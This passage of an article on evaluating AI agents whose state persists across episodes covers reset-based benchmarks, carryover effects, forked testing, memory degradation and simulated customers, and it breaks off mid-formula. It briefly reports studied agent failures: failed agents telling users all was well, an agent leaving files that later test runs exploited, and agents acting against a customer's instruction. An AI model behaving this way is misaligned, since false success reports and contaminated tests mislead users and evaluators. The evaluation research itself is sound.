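# Evaluating AI agents in persistent settings that cannot be rerun or reset

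## What is lost when a test cannot be rerun

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It reads a request, calls a program or opens a website, looks at the response, and continues until it reports that it has finished. Companies use agents to repair software, run office workflows and answer customers. Before they trust an agent with such work, they usually look at its score on a benchmark, a set of tasks with an automatic way of grading each attempt. Nearly all benchmarks depend on the tester being able to restore the environment after every attempt and let the same agent or a different one try again, an assumption so ordinary that few papers argue for it.

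Persistent settings break that assumption because what happens in one episode carries over to the next, in the agent's memory, in outside systems or in people. A support agent that deals with the same customers for months works in such a setting, and nobody can rerun a past month with the same customers and a different agent. Researchers have substitutes, from simulated customers to randomised tests, but each supplies only part of what a rerun would have given. Judging these substitutes requires knowing what a rerun provides.

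### What a reset buys

In a benchmark, the tester repeatedly sets up a fixed starting state, lets the agent act until it stops or hits a limit, scores the result, and then resets the agent and everything it acts on to an earlier state. *AstronOS* (2026) summarises the best-known examples. In SWE-bench, the agent writes a patch for a problem in a code repository, and tests check the patch. In τ-bench, it serves a simulated user under a company's rules, and the grader looks at the final state of a database. In OSWorld, it operates ordinary desktop applications. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes OSWorld as 369 tasks run in a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software, which a configuration file sets to the right starting state.

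Resetting a test environment takes real engineering because agents routinely alter files, accounts, settings and caches as they work. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers and phones, resets each platform differently. It reverts to a clean snapshot on Linux, restores stored machine images on Windows, clones a baseline machine on macOS and a simulator on iOS, and resets apps and device state on Android. It then loads the data for the task and arranges the applications the agent will see.

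When a test cannot be rerun, the first loss is independent repeats. *τ-bench* reports pass^k, the probability that k independent attempts at a task all succeed. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten has a pass^8 of 0.9 to the eighth power, about 0.43, but only if no attempt affects another. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) gives a small demonstration of attempts that do affect each other. It replayed fixed tool calls against a local service that kept its state between runs and applied each write after a set delay. When two runs shared the service, the first run's late write changed the second run's score in 150 of 200 pairs, which was every pair with a delay above zero, even though the tool calls never varied. When each run had its own storage, or when the testers waited for the write and verified the reset, the count fell to zero. The researchers chose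 the delays, so the counts don't show how common the problem is.

A reset also makes comparisons fair. Suppose a company wants to know whether to replace the agent it now uses (the incumbent) with a new one (the candidate). With a reset, both agents start from the same database, inbox and request, so any difference in their average scores beyond chance comes from the agents. Without a reset, the candidate starts from whatever state the incumbent left.

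A reset also makes failure harmless. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep durable state, describes an "episodic contract" under which the agent forgets everything at the end of a task. A successful attack then ends with the task, and a stale fact cannot mislead decisions in later tasks. Testers can run an agent a thousand times to measure how often it deletes the wrong files, without anyone losing a file.

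Even when a benchmark does reset, outsiders often cannot verify that the reset is complete. Casheekar and Tangirala read the public documents of ten agent evaluations, including SWE-bench, τ-bench and OSWorld. Eight explicitly describe how they reset state or deliberately retain it, but only three give explicit evidence for counting runs as separate trials. In eight of the ten, work could still be running when scoring begins, and none of those eight gives a complete rule for handling it. One reviewer did all the coding, and the documents may omit private safeguards. Still, leaks between runs do happen. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that one agent under test had left instructions and files that agents in later runs found and used.

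### Where effects persist

How much of this a tester can recover in a persistent setting depends on where the effects of an action end up.

| Where the effect stays | Example | Can a tester copy it? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's memory | A note that this customer accepts credits quickly | Yes | Yes, by restoring an earlier copy |
| Outside systems | A changed record, a payment, a sent message | Only where the tester controls the system | Sometimes, often only by a compensating action |
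| People | A customer who now expects a credit | No | No |

Memory is the easy case because it consists of files, database rows and logs, which a tester can save, restore, or fork by copying the saved state and continuing a separate run from it. Removing a single item is much harder than restoring the whole copy because, as Ding and colleagues point out, a fact that a user wants forgotten may already be in summaries, search indexes and stored procedures made from the original record.

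A company can duplicate its own test database, but not a bank, a supplier or the public internet. Payments and messages cannot be literally undone, because the agent does not own the systems that received them. The best available remedy is often another action that offsets the first, such as a refund. Restoring one system without the others can make matters worse. Ding and colleagues describe an agent that returns to a saved checkpoint after a crash and writes its requests again in slightly different words. The outside service treats them as new requests, and the customer pays twice.

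People are especially hard to reset, and there is good evidence that their experiences affect how they respond later. In *Toward An Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment with 1.5 million Uber riders who had experienced late rides. The most effective apology came with a coupon for a future trip. Some apologies, particularly repeated ones, did worse than no apology. A tester cannot return a rider to an earlier state to find out how they would have responded to the third apology without the first two.

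### One sequence for each customer

Statisticians studied this problem long before AI agents existed, and their terms apply well here. A history is everything that has happened so far in one customer relationship or one deployment. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions given the history. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model, prompt, tools and memory system together, so changing only the prompt creates a new policy. The equivalent in medicine is a dynamic treatment regime. Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, define it as a sequence of decision rules, one for each decision point, that take in the patient's record and earlier treatments and return the next treatment. Their rules are deterministic, but language models usually sample their output, so an agent's rule gives each action a probability.

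A potential outcome is the result that would follow from a given sequence of actions. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (Bojinov and Shephard, 2017) applies this idea to a single unit that either receives a treatment or does not at each of several times. Its example is a hedge fund that randomly assigned trading orders to human traders or to algorithms. The number of possible sequences doubles with each decision, from two with one decision to eight with three and 1,024 with ten, but the experimenter observes only one sequence for that unit.

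A test that cannot be rerun faces the sequential form of what statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. The textbook section *8.2 Problem of causal inference* credits the term to Donald Rubin and Paul Holland, and illustrates the problem with a patient named Joyce. She receives the standard treatment and lives another four years, so her doctors never learn that she would have lived only one more year with the new surgery. A benchmark with a reset avoids this problem almost entirely. The tester can send one agent down one path, restore the starting state, and send another agent down a second path, and so observe potential outcomes that exclude one another in ordinary life.

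Without a rerun, the tester has to compare different customers, or the same customer at different times, and both comparisons can mislead. Comparisons over time are distorted by carryover, the effect of an earlier action on later outcomes for the same customer or system, as when last month's credit changes how a customer reacts to this month's. Comparisons between customers are distorted by interference, the effect of one customer's treatment on another's outcome, which analyses usually assume is absent. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* uses breastfeeding as an example. One baby's weight normally does not depend on whether another baby is breastfed, but where families live close together, infections can pass from a less protected child to the others, so one baby's feeding can affect another's weight. Customers who share their experiences in a forum can similarly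 affect one another's outcomes. An agent can also cause interference if it uses one memory for all customers, because a lesson it stores after dealing with one customer can alter how it treats the next, even if the two never meet.

To link a recorded result to a potential outcome, Bojinov and Shephard also assume that the treatment comes in only one version. This is roughly true of a pill, but it may not be true of an agent's action. One agent can grant a credit warmly and at once, while another grants it after six grudging messages. An analyst who records both as "granted a credit" averages over differences that the customer noticed.

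### Why an action can pay and the policy lose

A support agent, for example, might deal with the same customer twice in a year, with the option of granting a credit each time. The figures below are invented, and for simplicity all customers are alike.

| Credit at first contact | Credit at second contact | Yearly profit from the customer |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100 |
| Yes | No | 90 |
| No | Yes | 110 |
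| Yes | Yes | 95 |

Write Y(a, b) for the profit, where a and b are 1 if the agent grants a credit at the first and second contact and 0 if it does not. One natural question is what a credit at the second contact is worth. For a customer who received nothing earlier, it adds Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) = 10. For a customer who already had a credit, it adds Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) = 5. With equal weight on the two histories, the average effect is

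½ × (10 + 5) = 7.5.

Another natural question is whether the company should run an agent that always grants a credit or one that never does. That comparison is

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = 95 − 100 = −5.

So a credit at the second contact earns money on average, but a policy of always granting credits loses money. Both figures are correct, and Bojinov and Shephard give a formula for each. The first is the effect of treatment at one time, averaged over what came just before, and the second is the total effect of constant treatment compared with constant control. The signs differ because the first figure holds the earlier contact fixed, while the always-grant policy changes it. A first credit costs 10 on its own, perhaps because it teaches the customer to complain, and it also reduces the gain from the second credit from 10 to 5, so granting both loses 5.

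More data of the same kind would not expose the mistake. Suppose the incumbent happens to grant a credit at 80% of first contacts, without regard to who the customer is. The average gain from a second credit in its records is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6, not 7.5. With other habits at the first contact the figure would move, but it would always lie between 5 and 10. An analyst with a million second contacts would see a firm positive effect and recommend credits across the board. That policy earns 95 per customer, and an agent that never grants a credit would earn 100. The best sequence in the table, a credit at the second contact only, yields 110, and an agent can follow it only if its rule looks at the history. (Which of these quantities an experiment recovers depends on how it randomises.)

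In cancer medicine, too, the treatment with the strongest immediate response may bring less benefit in the long run if it limits what doctors can do next, according to the review *Computer-Aided Drug Design for Immunosuppressive Tumor Microenvironment Reprogramming*. A benchmark that resets after every contact cannot detect such a reversal, however many tasks it contains, because it scores each contact from a fresh start and misses how one contact affects later ones.

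### Testing an agent with memory changes it

In the credit example, the customer carries the effects forward. An agent with memory does too, so a test affects the agent being tested. Strictly speaking, the policy stays the same, because the model, prompt, tools and memory system have not changed. But the policy now works from a longer history, which can change the agent's behaviour substantially.

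Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, measured the shift caused by a single earlier task. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail, such as whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest. In some runs, an agent completed one task successfully and then received a similar one, either on the same version or after the service had silently switched to the other. In other runs, the agent had no earlier task. When the documentation didn't explain what the values meant, agents succeeded in 63% of the final tasks without experience, 100% with experience of the same version, and 23% with experience of the other version.

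When only the documentation listed the fields, every agent without experience searched it before writing anything, but at most 6% of those that had already done a task did, whether or not that task was still a good guide. With complete documentation, 347 of 348 failed runs ended with a message telling the user that all was well. The six models include several light versions and none of the strongest now on sale, so the size of the drop may not carry over to the strongest models. For a tester, the direction of the effect matters more than its size. One practice task was enough to make a middling agent either perfect or poor, and a tester could not tell which from the agent's own account.

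The order of tasks also begins to matter. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) describes a system that speeds up agents by predicting what comes next. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the version with full memory predicted correctly 38.0% of the time when similar tasks were grouped together and 42.4% when they were in shuffled order. Without memory, accuracy on ALFWorld changed by less than one percentage point. A 4.4-point gap is enough to reverse the ranking of two close competitors, and the best memory configuration in that study did change with task order on some benchmarks.

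A tester therefore has to choose whether to leave the agent's memory on. Switching it off makes repeated trials independent again, but the results then describe a policy that the company does not intend to run. If memory stays on, the second trial tests an agent that has already been through the first. The tester can partly avoid this problem by questioning the agent without letting it save anything to memory. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) does this at set checkpoints, with questions about stored facts. This method can test what an agent remembers, but it is harder to find out what the agent will do to a live account without letting it act.

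### How far benchmarks still reset

The survey by Ding and colleagues gives the broadest picture of current practice, covering 435 works on agents with durable state. They searched hardest for work on control and repair, which they expected to be scarce. Even so, 269 of the works deal with retrieving stored state and 200 with writing it, while only 27 offer a way to roll back decisions affected by stored state. None reports how often recovery succeeds after corruption or what resources it requires. The counts are approximate, because the collection is not exhaustive and a second coder who labelled a sample blind agreed with the first on about 82% of these stage labels, but the tenfold gap between retrieval and rollback is large enough to allow for considerable error.

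According to the survey, WorkArena, OSWorld and AppWorld, among the more realistic tests of office and computer work, all reset the environment at each task, along with the agent's identity, the user's consent and any accumulated permissions. AppWorld comes closest to the problem, since its agents make payment requests and delete library items in simulated applications. Its graders check whether the agent produced the right effect, but not whether anyone could have reversed a wrong one. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) similarly describes ALFWorld, SWE-bench and several related benchmarks as "episodic, reset-centric".

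Newer benchmarks let some state persist. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) puts agents through streams of requests in 18 environments, with 24 requests in the cinema-booking stream and 32 in one on carbon credits. In *EvoArena*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared twelve earlier benchmarks and rated three as partly having an environment that evolves across versions, and none as fully having one. EvoArena chains successive versions of a task, so a changed file path or permission stays changed, and current agents average 39.6% on it. In its terminal tasks, however, the benchmark's designers write every change in advance, and each version starts in its own fixed container. An agent that damages the environment in version two therefore starts version three from the designers' copy, without that damage.

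When damage from one task is left in place for the next, the test yields fewer independent observations. Casheekar and Tangirala argue that when state carries over on purpose, the proper unit of analysis is the connected stream, so 24 linked bookings count as one observation. In a simulation, evaluators can collect more observations by rerunning the whole stream as often as the budget allows. A company with a live support agent has only one stream per customer, and if the customers share the agent's memory, it may have only one stream in total.

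## Testing on copies: saved agent states and simulated customers

A company can observe only one live sequence of events for each customer, but it can copy the agent's memory, the agent's working files and any databases the company controls. Copying provides most of the benefits of resetting the software but cannot reset the customer, so tests of service agents usually pair copied software with simulated customers. Checking that the copied software matches the original is much easier than checking that a simulated customer behaves like a real one.

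### Running a forked test

Suppose a support agent has been in use for six months and the company wants to try a new prompt. The tester pauses the agent, waits for unfinished writes, and saves everything that could affect what happens next: memory, files, databases, the versions of the model and tools, the date, and the state of any random number generator. She restores this state in two environments that share nothing and first runs the unchanged agent in both. Any systematic difference between them then comes from the copying. Next she restores both copies again, changes the prompt in one, sends both the same request, and lets both finish. The difference between the two results is one observation. She repeats this from many saved states, preferably with different customers and dates.

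The tester can also change a single action and let the same agent continue, which measures the effect of that action. Replacing the agent for the whole run compares two policies instead. In the credit example, the two comparisons gave results with opposite signs, so the tester has to decide in advance which one she needs.

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for a usable copy. An environment is forkable over h steps if any fixed sequence of h actions leads to the same distribution of results from the restored state as from the original. The number of steps matters because a copy can match the original for ten steps and fail at the eleventh, for example because a login has expired.

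An agent's memory is easy to copy, so some tests start from the state of a real agent. Letta, which makes software for agents with memory, bases the memory in its Context-Bench V2 on agents it has run internally for a long time. It runs each scenario twice, once with the original, often untidy memory and once with the duplicates removed.

### Why pairs need fewer runs

Two runs that start from the same saved state share whatever makes that state easy or hard. The invented figures below are for 100 saved states, with both agents run once from each state.

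| | Incumbent succeeds | Incumbent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate succeeds | 55 | 15 |
| Candidate fails | 5 | 25 |

The candidate succeeds in 70 states and the incumbent in 60. Write X for the candidate's result and Y for the incumbent's, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

If the two agents had run from unrelated states, the covariance would be zero and the variance of the difference between their results would be 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45. In the table, both succeed in 55% of states, compared with the 42% expected if their results were unrelated, so the covariance is 0.13 and the variance falls to 0.19. To estimate the 10-point gain with a standard error of 3 points, the tester needs about 500 runs of each agent without pairing and about 211 with it.

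How much pairing helps depends on the covariance, which a tester can measure. Li and colleagues measured it while training a coding agent whose runs either pass or fail. The average covariance between original runs and branches at similar points of the same task rose from 0.044 early in training to 0.128 at the end. The maximum possible for pass-or-fail results is 0.25. They treat lower noise as something to check in each setting, because it isn't guaranteed.

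Sharing random numbers can raise the covariance further. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) couples the random draws of its two branches while keeping each branch's distribution correct. With language models, though, a shared seed helps less and less once the branches have produced different text, because the same draw then decides a different choice in each branch.

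### What breaks the pairing

A tester can reduce randomness by making the model always pick its most likely next word, which is called greedy decoding, but runs still won't be fully repeatable. When Li and colleagues evaluated two untrained coding agents three times each with greedy decoding, the scores varied with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. They attribute this variation to the model's computation and the test environment. Greedy decoding also changes the agent's policy, so the branches no longer show how the deployed agent would behave.

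To find unstable environments, Li and colleagues ran the known correct solution to every task three times, in separate environments with different seeds and test orders. They kept a task only if all three runs gave identical results, which removed 6.8% of the candidates from one collection and 9.4% from another. In the first collection, most of the discarded tasks depended on the order in which a program lists a set, on randomised hashing, or on time zones. Unstable tasks can still get through, because a test that fails 5% of the time has a probability of 0.95³, or about 86%, of passing all three runs.

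The date can change a service agent's task. If a tester saves a state in January and restores it in June, the customer's refund period has ended and the agent should now refuse the refund. Both branches, and every tool that checks the date, then need to use a simulated date.

Outside services are harder to copy, because the tester can't save their state. Li and colleagues froze the software packages that their tasks download, and recorded the web requests and responses made while the correct solution ran. During later runs, the environment returns the recorded response if a request's method, address and content match, and reports an error otherwise. This works when both branches send the same requests, but a candidate that contacts a supplier in a new way gets an error. The tester can supply the missing response with a simulated tool, as OpenAI does in its Deployment Simulation, or with a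 model of the environment learned from records, but the result then depends on the quality of the simulation.

### Forks that value a single decision

Most of the 2026 work on forked environments uses them in training, to learn which of an agent's actions led to success, but the same measurements are useful in evaluation. Li and colleagues let a coding agent finish a task, then choose up to four points in the run where the agent was unsure, preferring steps that change files. At each point they restore the environment, sample a different action, and let the same agent continue to the end. If the original run passed and the branch failed, the original action receives a credit of 1; if both passed or both failed, it receives 0; and if only the branch passed, it receives −1. A single credit is very noisy, but the average credit measures how much the chosen action raises the pass rate over the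 available alternatives when this agent continues the run.

The 14-billion-parameter agent trained this way solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, compared with 36.4% for the same agent trained only on final results. Forking increased computing time from 188 to 321 hours on H100 processors. Ordinary training reached 36.7% when given the same elapsed time on the same machine, so forking was the better use of that time. In a smaller experiment, the advantage disappeared when copying and replaying required between two and four times as much computing. The same could happen in persistent settings, where each saved state may include months of records.

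Meng and colleagues reduce the work by forking only some decisions. A predictor first estimates the value d of every decision. They then fork each decision at random with known probability q, and each fork gives an observed difference D. The corrected estimate is d if there was no fork, and d + (D − d)/q if there was. Suppose d is 0.2, q is one quarter and the fork shows a difference of 1. The estimate is 0.2 in three cases out of four and 3.4 in the fourth, which averages to exactly 1. The method is therefore right on average even when the predictor is poor, but the occasional corrections are large. In a small artificial environment whose futures they could list completely, the method cut the typical error from 0.116 to 0.067.

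Both methods let the same agent finish both branches, and Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, show how much depends on that. They took failed runs of an agent, listed possible replacements for single actions, and measured each replacement's gain as

p(success | new action) − p(success | original action),

with the deployed agent finishing every branch. Then they let other agents finish the branches and choose the best replacement. In ALFWorld's household tasks, a 14-billion-parameter model chose replacements that were worth 0.25 less in success probability to a deployed 7-billion-parameter agent than those chosen from the agent's own runs. Twenty runs of the larger model per replacement were worth no more than two of the agent's own.

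Greedy decoding of the deployed agent lost 0.08 to 0.13. A version of the agent with one more round of training lost 0.55 to 0.60 when it chose for its predecessor. In a customer-service benchmark, where choosing well was worth only 0.10, a substitute lost 0.03. The agents were small, but the loss occurs because different agents need different help, which applies at any size. So if a company forks a state saved last spring and finishes the branches with this autumn's model, it learns about the new model, even if every file in the copy is correct.

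### Questioning an agent without teaching it

Some tests of a long-lived agent only require it to answer a question. A read-only probe collects the answer without letting the agent store the exchange. Otherwise a question such as "Which number is my library card?" could lead the agent to look up the fact, save a note about it, and do better at the next test. In some memory systems a search also alters the store, for example by marking an item as recently used, so blocking writes isn't enough. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* therefore freezes the memory at every checkpoint and questions such systems on a copy. It also archives every frozen memory so that another model can later answer the same questions from the same stored state.

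These probes are the basis of the paper's benchmark, AgingBench, which tests ten memory systems and six models in over 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions. A program writes each series of conversations in advance. In one series, the user mentions early that their library membership number is 46912, and in later sessions gives the numbers of an uncle and a cousin. Because the program planted every fact, the right answer at each checkpoint is known, and replies can be scored by fixed rules. In the main experiments, the series has 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models read), with ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50. A strong model given the full history answered 99% of the questions correctly, so failures come mostly from memory rather than unclear questions.

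The benchmark separates four kinds of degradation:

- Compression is the share of early facts that the memory no longer contains at the last checkpoint.
- Interference is the fall in accuracy on facts that the memory still contains, as similar facts crowd them out. (This has nothing to do with interference between customers, so "crowding" is the better name here.)
- Revision is the share of changed facts for which the agent gives an outdated value.
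- Maintenance is the extra loss of stored facts after an event such as a change of model, compared with a run without that event.

The table shows the losses for six of the ten systems. GPT-6 Luna answered the questions and also wrote the memory for systems that needed a model to do so. Lower losses are better.

| Memory system | Compression | Crowding | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
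| Naive RAG: keeps every exchange, searches for similar ones | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| MemoryOS: keeps exchanges, with summaries by topic | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Self-managed: model edits a notebook after each session | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Summarize: model rewrites one summary after each session | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Consolidating: keeps the last session, summarises the rest | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
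| SimpleMem: extracts facts, plans its searches | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

Systems that keep everything lose no facts but often return outdated versions of them, while systems that rewrite a short summary track changes well but lose most of the facts that never changed. The paper concludes that no system is best on all four counts. That is strictly true, but SimpleMem comes close here, and its largest loss with Claude Haiku 5.5 is 0.06. The trade-off seems to come from particular designs more than from memory itself.

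Accuracy also fell when a fact had changed more times. In the 200-session runs, Naive RAG gave the current value of a fact 97% of the time when the fact had had six versions and 32% of the time when it had had thirty. GPT-6 Luna correctly said how many versions there had been 92% of the time with six and 6% of the time with thirty, even when given the whole history.

### Finding the faulty part

A wrong answer doesn't reveal whether the agent failed to store the fact, failed to find it, or had it and misused it. AgingBench separates these by replacing parts of the memory with perfect ones, called oracles, and asking the same questions again. With A₁ for the normal agent's accuracy, A₂ for its accuracy when an oracle finds the relevant items in its own memory, and A₃ for its accuracy when an oracle supplies the relevant passages of the original conversations, the errors are

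retrieval = A₂ − A₁, writing = A₃ − A₂, use = 1 − A₃.

The three add up to the total error, 1 − A₁. The oracles also supply the competing facts without marking which one is right, so the agent still has to choose.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* traces how seven systems answered one question, which bank the user's budget app works with. The correct answer was ZephyrBank, but six systems answered StarlingBank, which works with a friend's app. Perfect retrieval corrected three of the six, so their memories held the answer and the search had missed it or its context. The other three recovered only when they received the original conversation, because they had never stored the link or had since deleted it. A company should improve the search in the first three systems and the rules for writing memory in the others. A better model improves only the steps that the model performs. Replacing GPT-4o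 mini with GPT-6 Luna raised accuracy at session 50 from 8% to 94% when the model read the full history, but only from 58% to 62% with Naive RAG, where a search decides what the model sees.

The paper tests a model change by forking a run at session 30. In one branch, a second model takes over all writing to the memory built so far, while the original model continues to answer the questions. A paired run keeps the first model throughout. Without that run, a tester would blame the change for facts that the memory was going to lose anyway. When GPT-4o mini took over from GPT-6 Luna, the share of stored facts that the self-managed notebook kept was 18 percentage points lower than in the paired run. With the reverse change, it was 21 points higher. Each result comes from 18 series that varied widely, but both differences are about three standard errors from zero. Memories that store exchanges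 and search them were almost unaffected.

Switching to a newer model is not always safe. When Haiku 5.5 took over a Consolidating memory that Claude Haiku 4.5 had built, the loss was 64 points. Haiku 5.5 discards far more in this kind of memory even when it runs the memory from the start, and it did the same after the switch. Before a routine upgrade, a company with such a memory could copy it and run both models on the copies through a few weeks of recorded conversations, at little cost and no risk to customers.

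### Questions overstate what an agent can do

Most of AgingBench's probes are direct questions, such as "Who is my current nutritionist?" AgingBench also tested them as requests for work, such as drafting an email to the nutritionist about next month's meal plan. Accuracy fell across the memory systems and scenarios tested, although a model that had the evidence could still answer the requests. An indirect request gives the agent less to search for, and an agent busy with a draft can overlook a fact it has. Most failed replies still looked complete but contained a placeholder or another person's name, and only a minority asked the user. The paper treats scores on direct questions as a rough upper limit on performance in use.

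*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) reports a similar result for agents that have to act. Its benchmark, MERIT, uses groups of four to six linked episodes. In one example, a customer and the agent agree on a refund amount, but the customer asks the agent not to pay yet. The agent has to pay the right sum in a later episode, and in the hardest version the amount changes in between. With a memory that searches past episodes, GPT-4.1 mini had the latest value in its context in 55 such episodes and acted on it in 30. The true share is probably higher, because the automatic check misses some uses of a reformatted value, but a test of only whether the agent could state the amount would have missed the problem.

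Early trials of MERIT also revealed a leak that appears only when state persists. Some agents paid a refund immediately, although the customer had asked them to wait. In the later episode, the grader found the correct refund in the database and recorded a success, even if the agent had done nothing in that episode. Mishra and Mishra solved this with delta scoring, which credits a success only if the condition was false at the start of the episode and true at the end. Of 9,940 episodes, 22 began with the condition already satisfied, and all 22 now count as failures. A separate check confirms that the needed fact doesn't appear in the later episode's inputs or in the initial database. Agents without memory then scored zero on the tasks that required memory, which is good evidence that both leaks are closed.

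Delta scoring measures what the agent did in this episode, but it can give odd results about the customer's situation. In those 22 cases the refund was already in place, so an agent that noticed this and rightly left it alone still fails. It's better to report such episodes separately and to score the early refund as an error. Delta scoring also doesn't correct for inherited damage, where an earlier mistake makes success impossible and the agent in the later episode is marked as failing. Linked episodes are therefore not independent observations. Mishra and Mishra account for this in their uncertainty estimates by resampling whole groups of episodes.

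### Simulated customers

AgingBench fixes the user's messages in advance, so they don't change if the agent annoys, reassures or spoils the user. To test such reactions on copies of the agent, the tester needs a user simulator, a language model that plays the customer. The simulator receives a persona, a goal, some facts and the conversation so far, and returns the next message. For tests over many sessions, it also receives a history and instructions about how the customer's wishes change. The result depends on the simulator responding to the agent's conduct as real customers would, including conduct that no customer has yet encountered.

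*MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 161 tasks involving reservations, orders and memberships. Each task spans several sessions, and users may change their preferences or refer to earlier conversations. People acted out the earlier sessions, and a Qwen model plays the user in the evaluation. To succeed, the agent has to leave the database in the right state, answer the request, and call the right tools in the right order. The best agent, Gemma 4 31B, solved 78% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts but only 48% in all three. Agents often skipped checks, such as looking up the customer's current membership benefits, and relied on information from earlier sessions instead.

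That is a real weakness of agents with memory, and a single-session benchmark would not reveal it. But people produced the earlier sessions, so the tested agent did not shape its relationship with the customer. If its own style would have driven the customer away in the second session, the test can't show it. The simulated user also draws on a stored record of the dialogue, while real customers forget what they said and misremember what the agent promised. AMemGym, another memory benchmark, at least questions the agent about conversations it took part in.

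Microsoft's *An open-source benchmark that measures what memory does for AI agents* describes STATE-Bench, which tests whether memory of past tasks helps an agent follow procedures. Its 450 tasks cover travel, customer support and shopping. Each is instead a self-contained scenario with its own database, so the agent may carry experience from one task to the next, but the simulated customers don't. Without memory, GPT-5.1 succeeded in all five attempts on only about 30% of the travel tasks. The simulated user follows exhaustive rules for each task. Microsoft reports that it adds only about 1% variance, and concludes that success or failure reflects the agent's performance. The low variance shows that the simulator behaves consistently, but it could still be consistently more patient than real customers.

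### How simulated users compare with people

The largest comparison of human and simulated users so far is by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people replace τ-bench's simulated customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, and also ran the same agent, GPT-5.2, with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks.

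This may be because the simulators wrote differently from people. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, and people in 15% of theirs. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once and to politely suggest another approach in situations where people complained. Agents had lower success rates with four models built specifically to imitate users than with people, but mainly because those models followed their instructions badly, so a lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean that a simulator is more realistic.

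Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated users underestimated an agent's success with people on some tasks and overestimated it on others. They chose 18 retail tasks from τ-bench at six levels of difficulty, from tasks on which the agent never succeeded with a simulated user to tasks on which it always did. The agent's average success rate was 50% with simulated users, by design, and 45.2% with people in the United States, but the average absolute gap across the levels was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, where it had never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where its success rate was 60% with simulated users, it was 39.0% with people. Part of the first difference is probably an artefact, since the agent would do somewhat better in any new trial on tasks chosen because it had failed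 them five times out of five, but that doesn't explain the second difference.

The simulator's errors also differ between groups of customers. Speakers of Standard American English had a success rate of 50.6%, almost exactly what the simulator predicted, while speakers of African American Vernacular English had a rate of 39.4%. Replacing the model that played the user, with the agent unchanged, raised the score on all the retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%, which a company could easily mistake for an improvement in its agent.

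Simulators are no better as judges. Zhou and colleagues had people and models rate the same conversations, and GPT-5.1 gave the agent much higher ratings than people did for how human it seemed and whether the rater would use it again. The automatic grader was also a poor guide to satisfaction. Among the conversations it marked as failures, people considered 70.6% successful. They considered 33% of those it passed to be failures or only partial successes. Attempts to improve simulators by prompting have had mixed results. When the researchers wrote a persona based on their own findings, some of the simulator's habits moved closer to people's, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. But they also cite *SimulatorArena*, which compared simulated and real users in tutoring and document writing and found that simulators with detailed user profiles agree better with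 human ratings.

In both τ-bench studies, paid participants acted out a customer's problem in a single conversation. They had none of their own money at stake and no earlier bad service to remember, so the gap between simulated and real customers may well be larger than either study measured.

### Whether rankings survive a long relationship

The main objection to simulated relationships is that small errors accumulate. A customer who is slightly too forgiving in the first session enters the second in the wrong mood, receives different treatment, and moves further from what a real customer would have done. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) puts a limit on one form of this drift. If the error at each turn is at most ε, the variance of the weights that would correct the simulated dialogues to match real ones is at most

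(1 + ε)ᵀ − 1

after T turns. With the estimated ε of about 0.01 and conversations of up to six turns, this is about 0.06, and the growth is close to a straight line. But a customer who writes eight messages a month produces 96 in a year, and the limit is then about 1.6. By the usual rule for weighted samples, 1,000 simulated relationships could then be worth as little as 385 correctly distributed ones. The real drift may be smaller, since this is an upper limit, or larger, if ε grows once the simulator has to portray months of experience.

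Its measurements suggest that simulated users lack some of the behaviour that makes up a relationship. With an agent absent from the simulator's training, real users refined their requests step by step in 31.7% of cases, compared with 12.5% for a simulator with a fixed description of the user. *PersonaForge* (2026) found that users explicitly pointed out an error in 38.7% of recorded real sessions with several user messages. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) compares simulated users of coding agents with recorded ones. A common simulator error there is passivity, where the simulated user lets the agent continue when the real one stepped in, or keeps the session going after the real one had stopped. In a simulation of a year, a customer who never leaves is a serious flaw, because leaving is often the outcome the company most wants to predict.

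Defenders of simulation can reply that a company usually needs to know which of two agents is better, and not the exact score of either. If the simulator adds 14 points to both agents, the difference between them is correct. More generally, with m for an agent's success with people and b for the simulator's error with that agent, the simulated difference is

(m₁ − m₂) + (b₁ − b₂),

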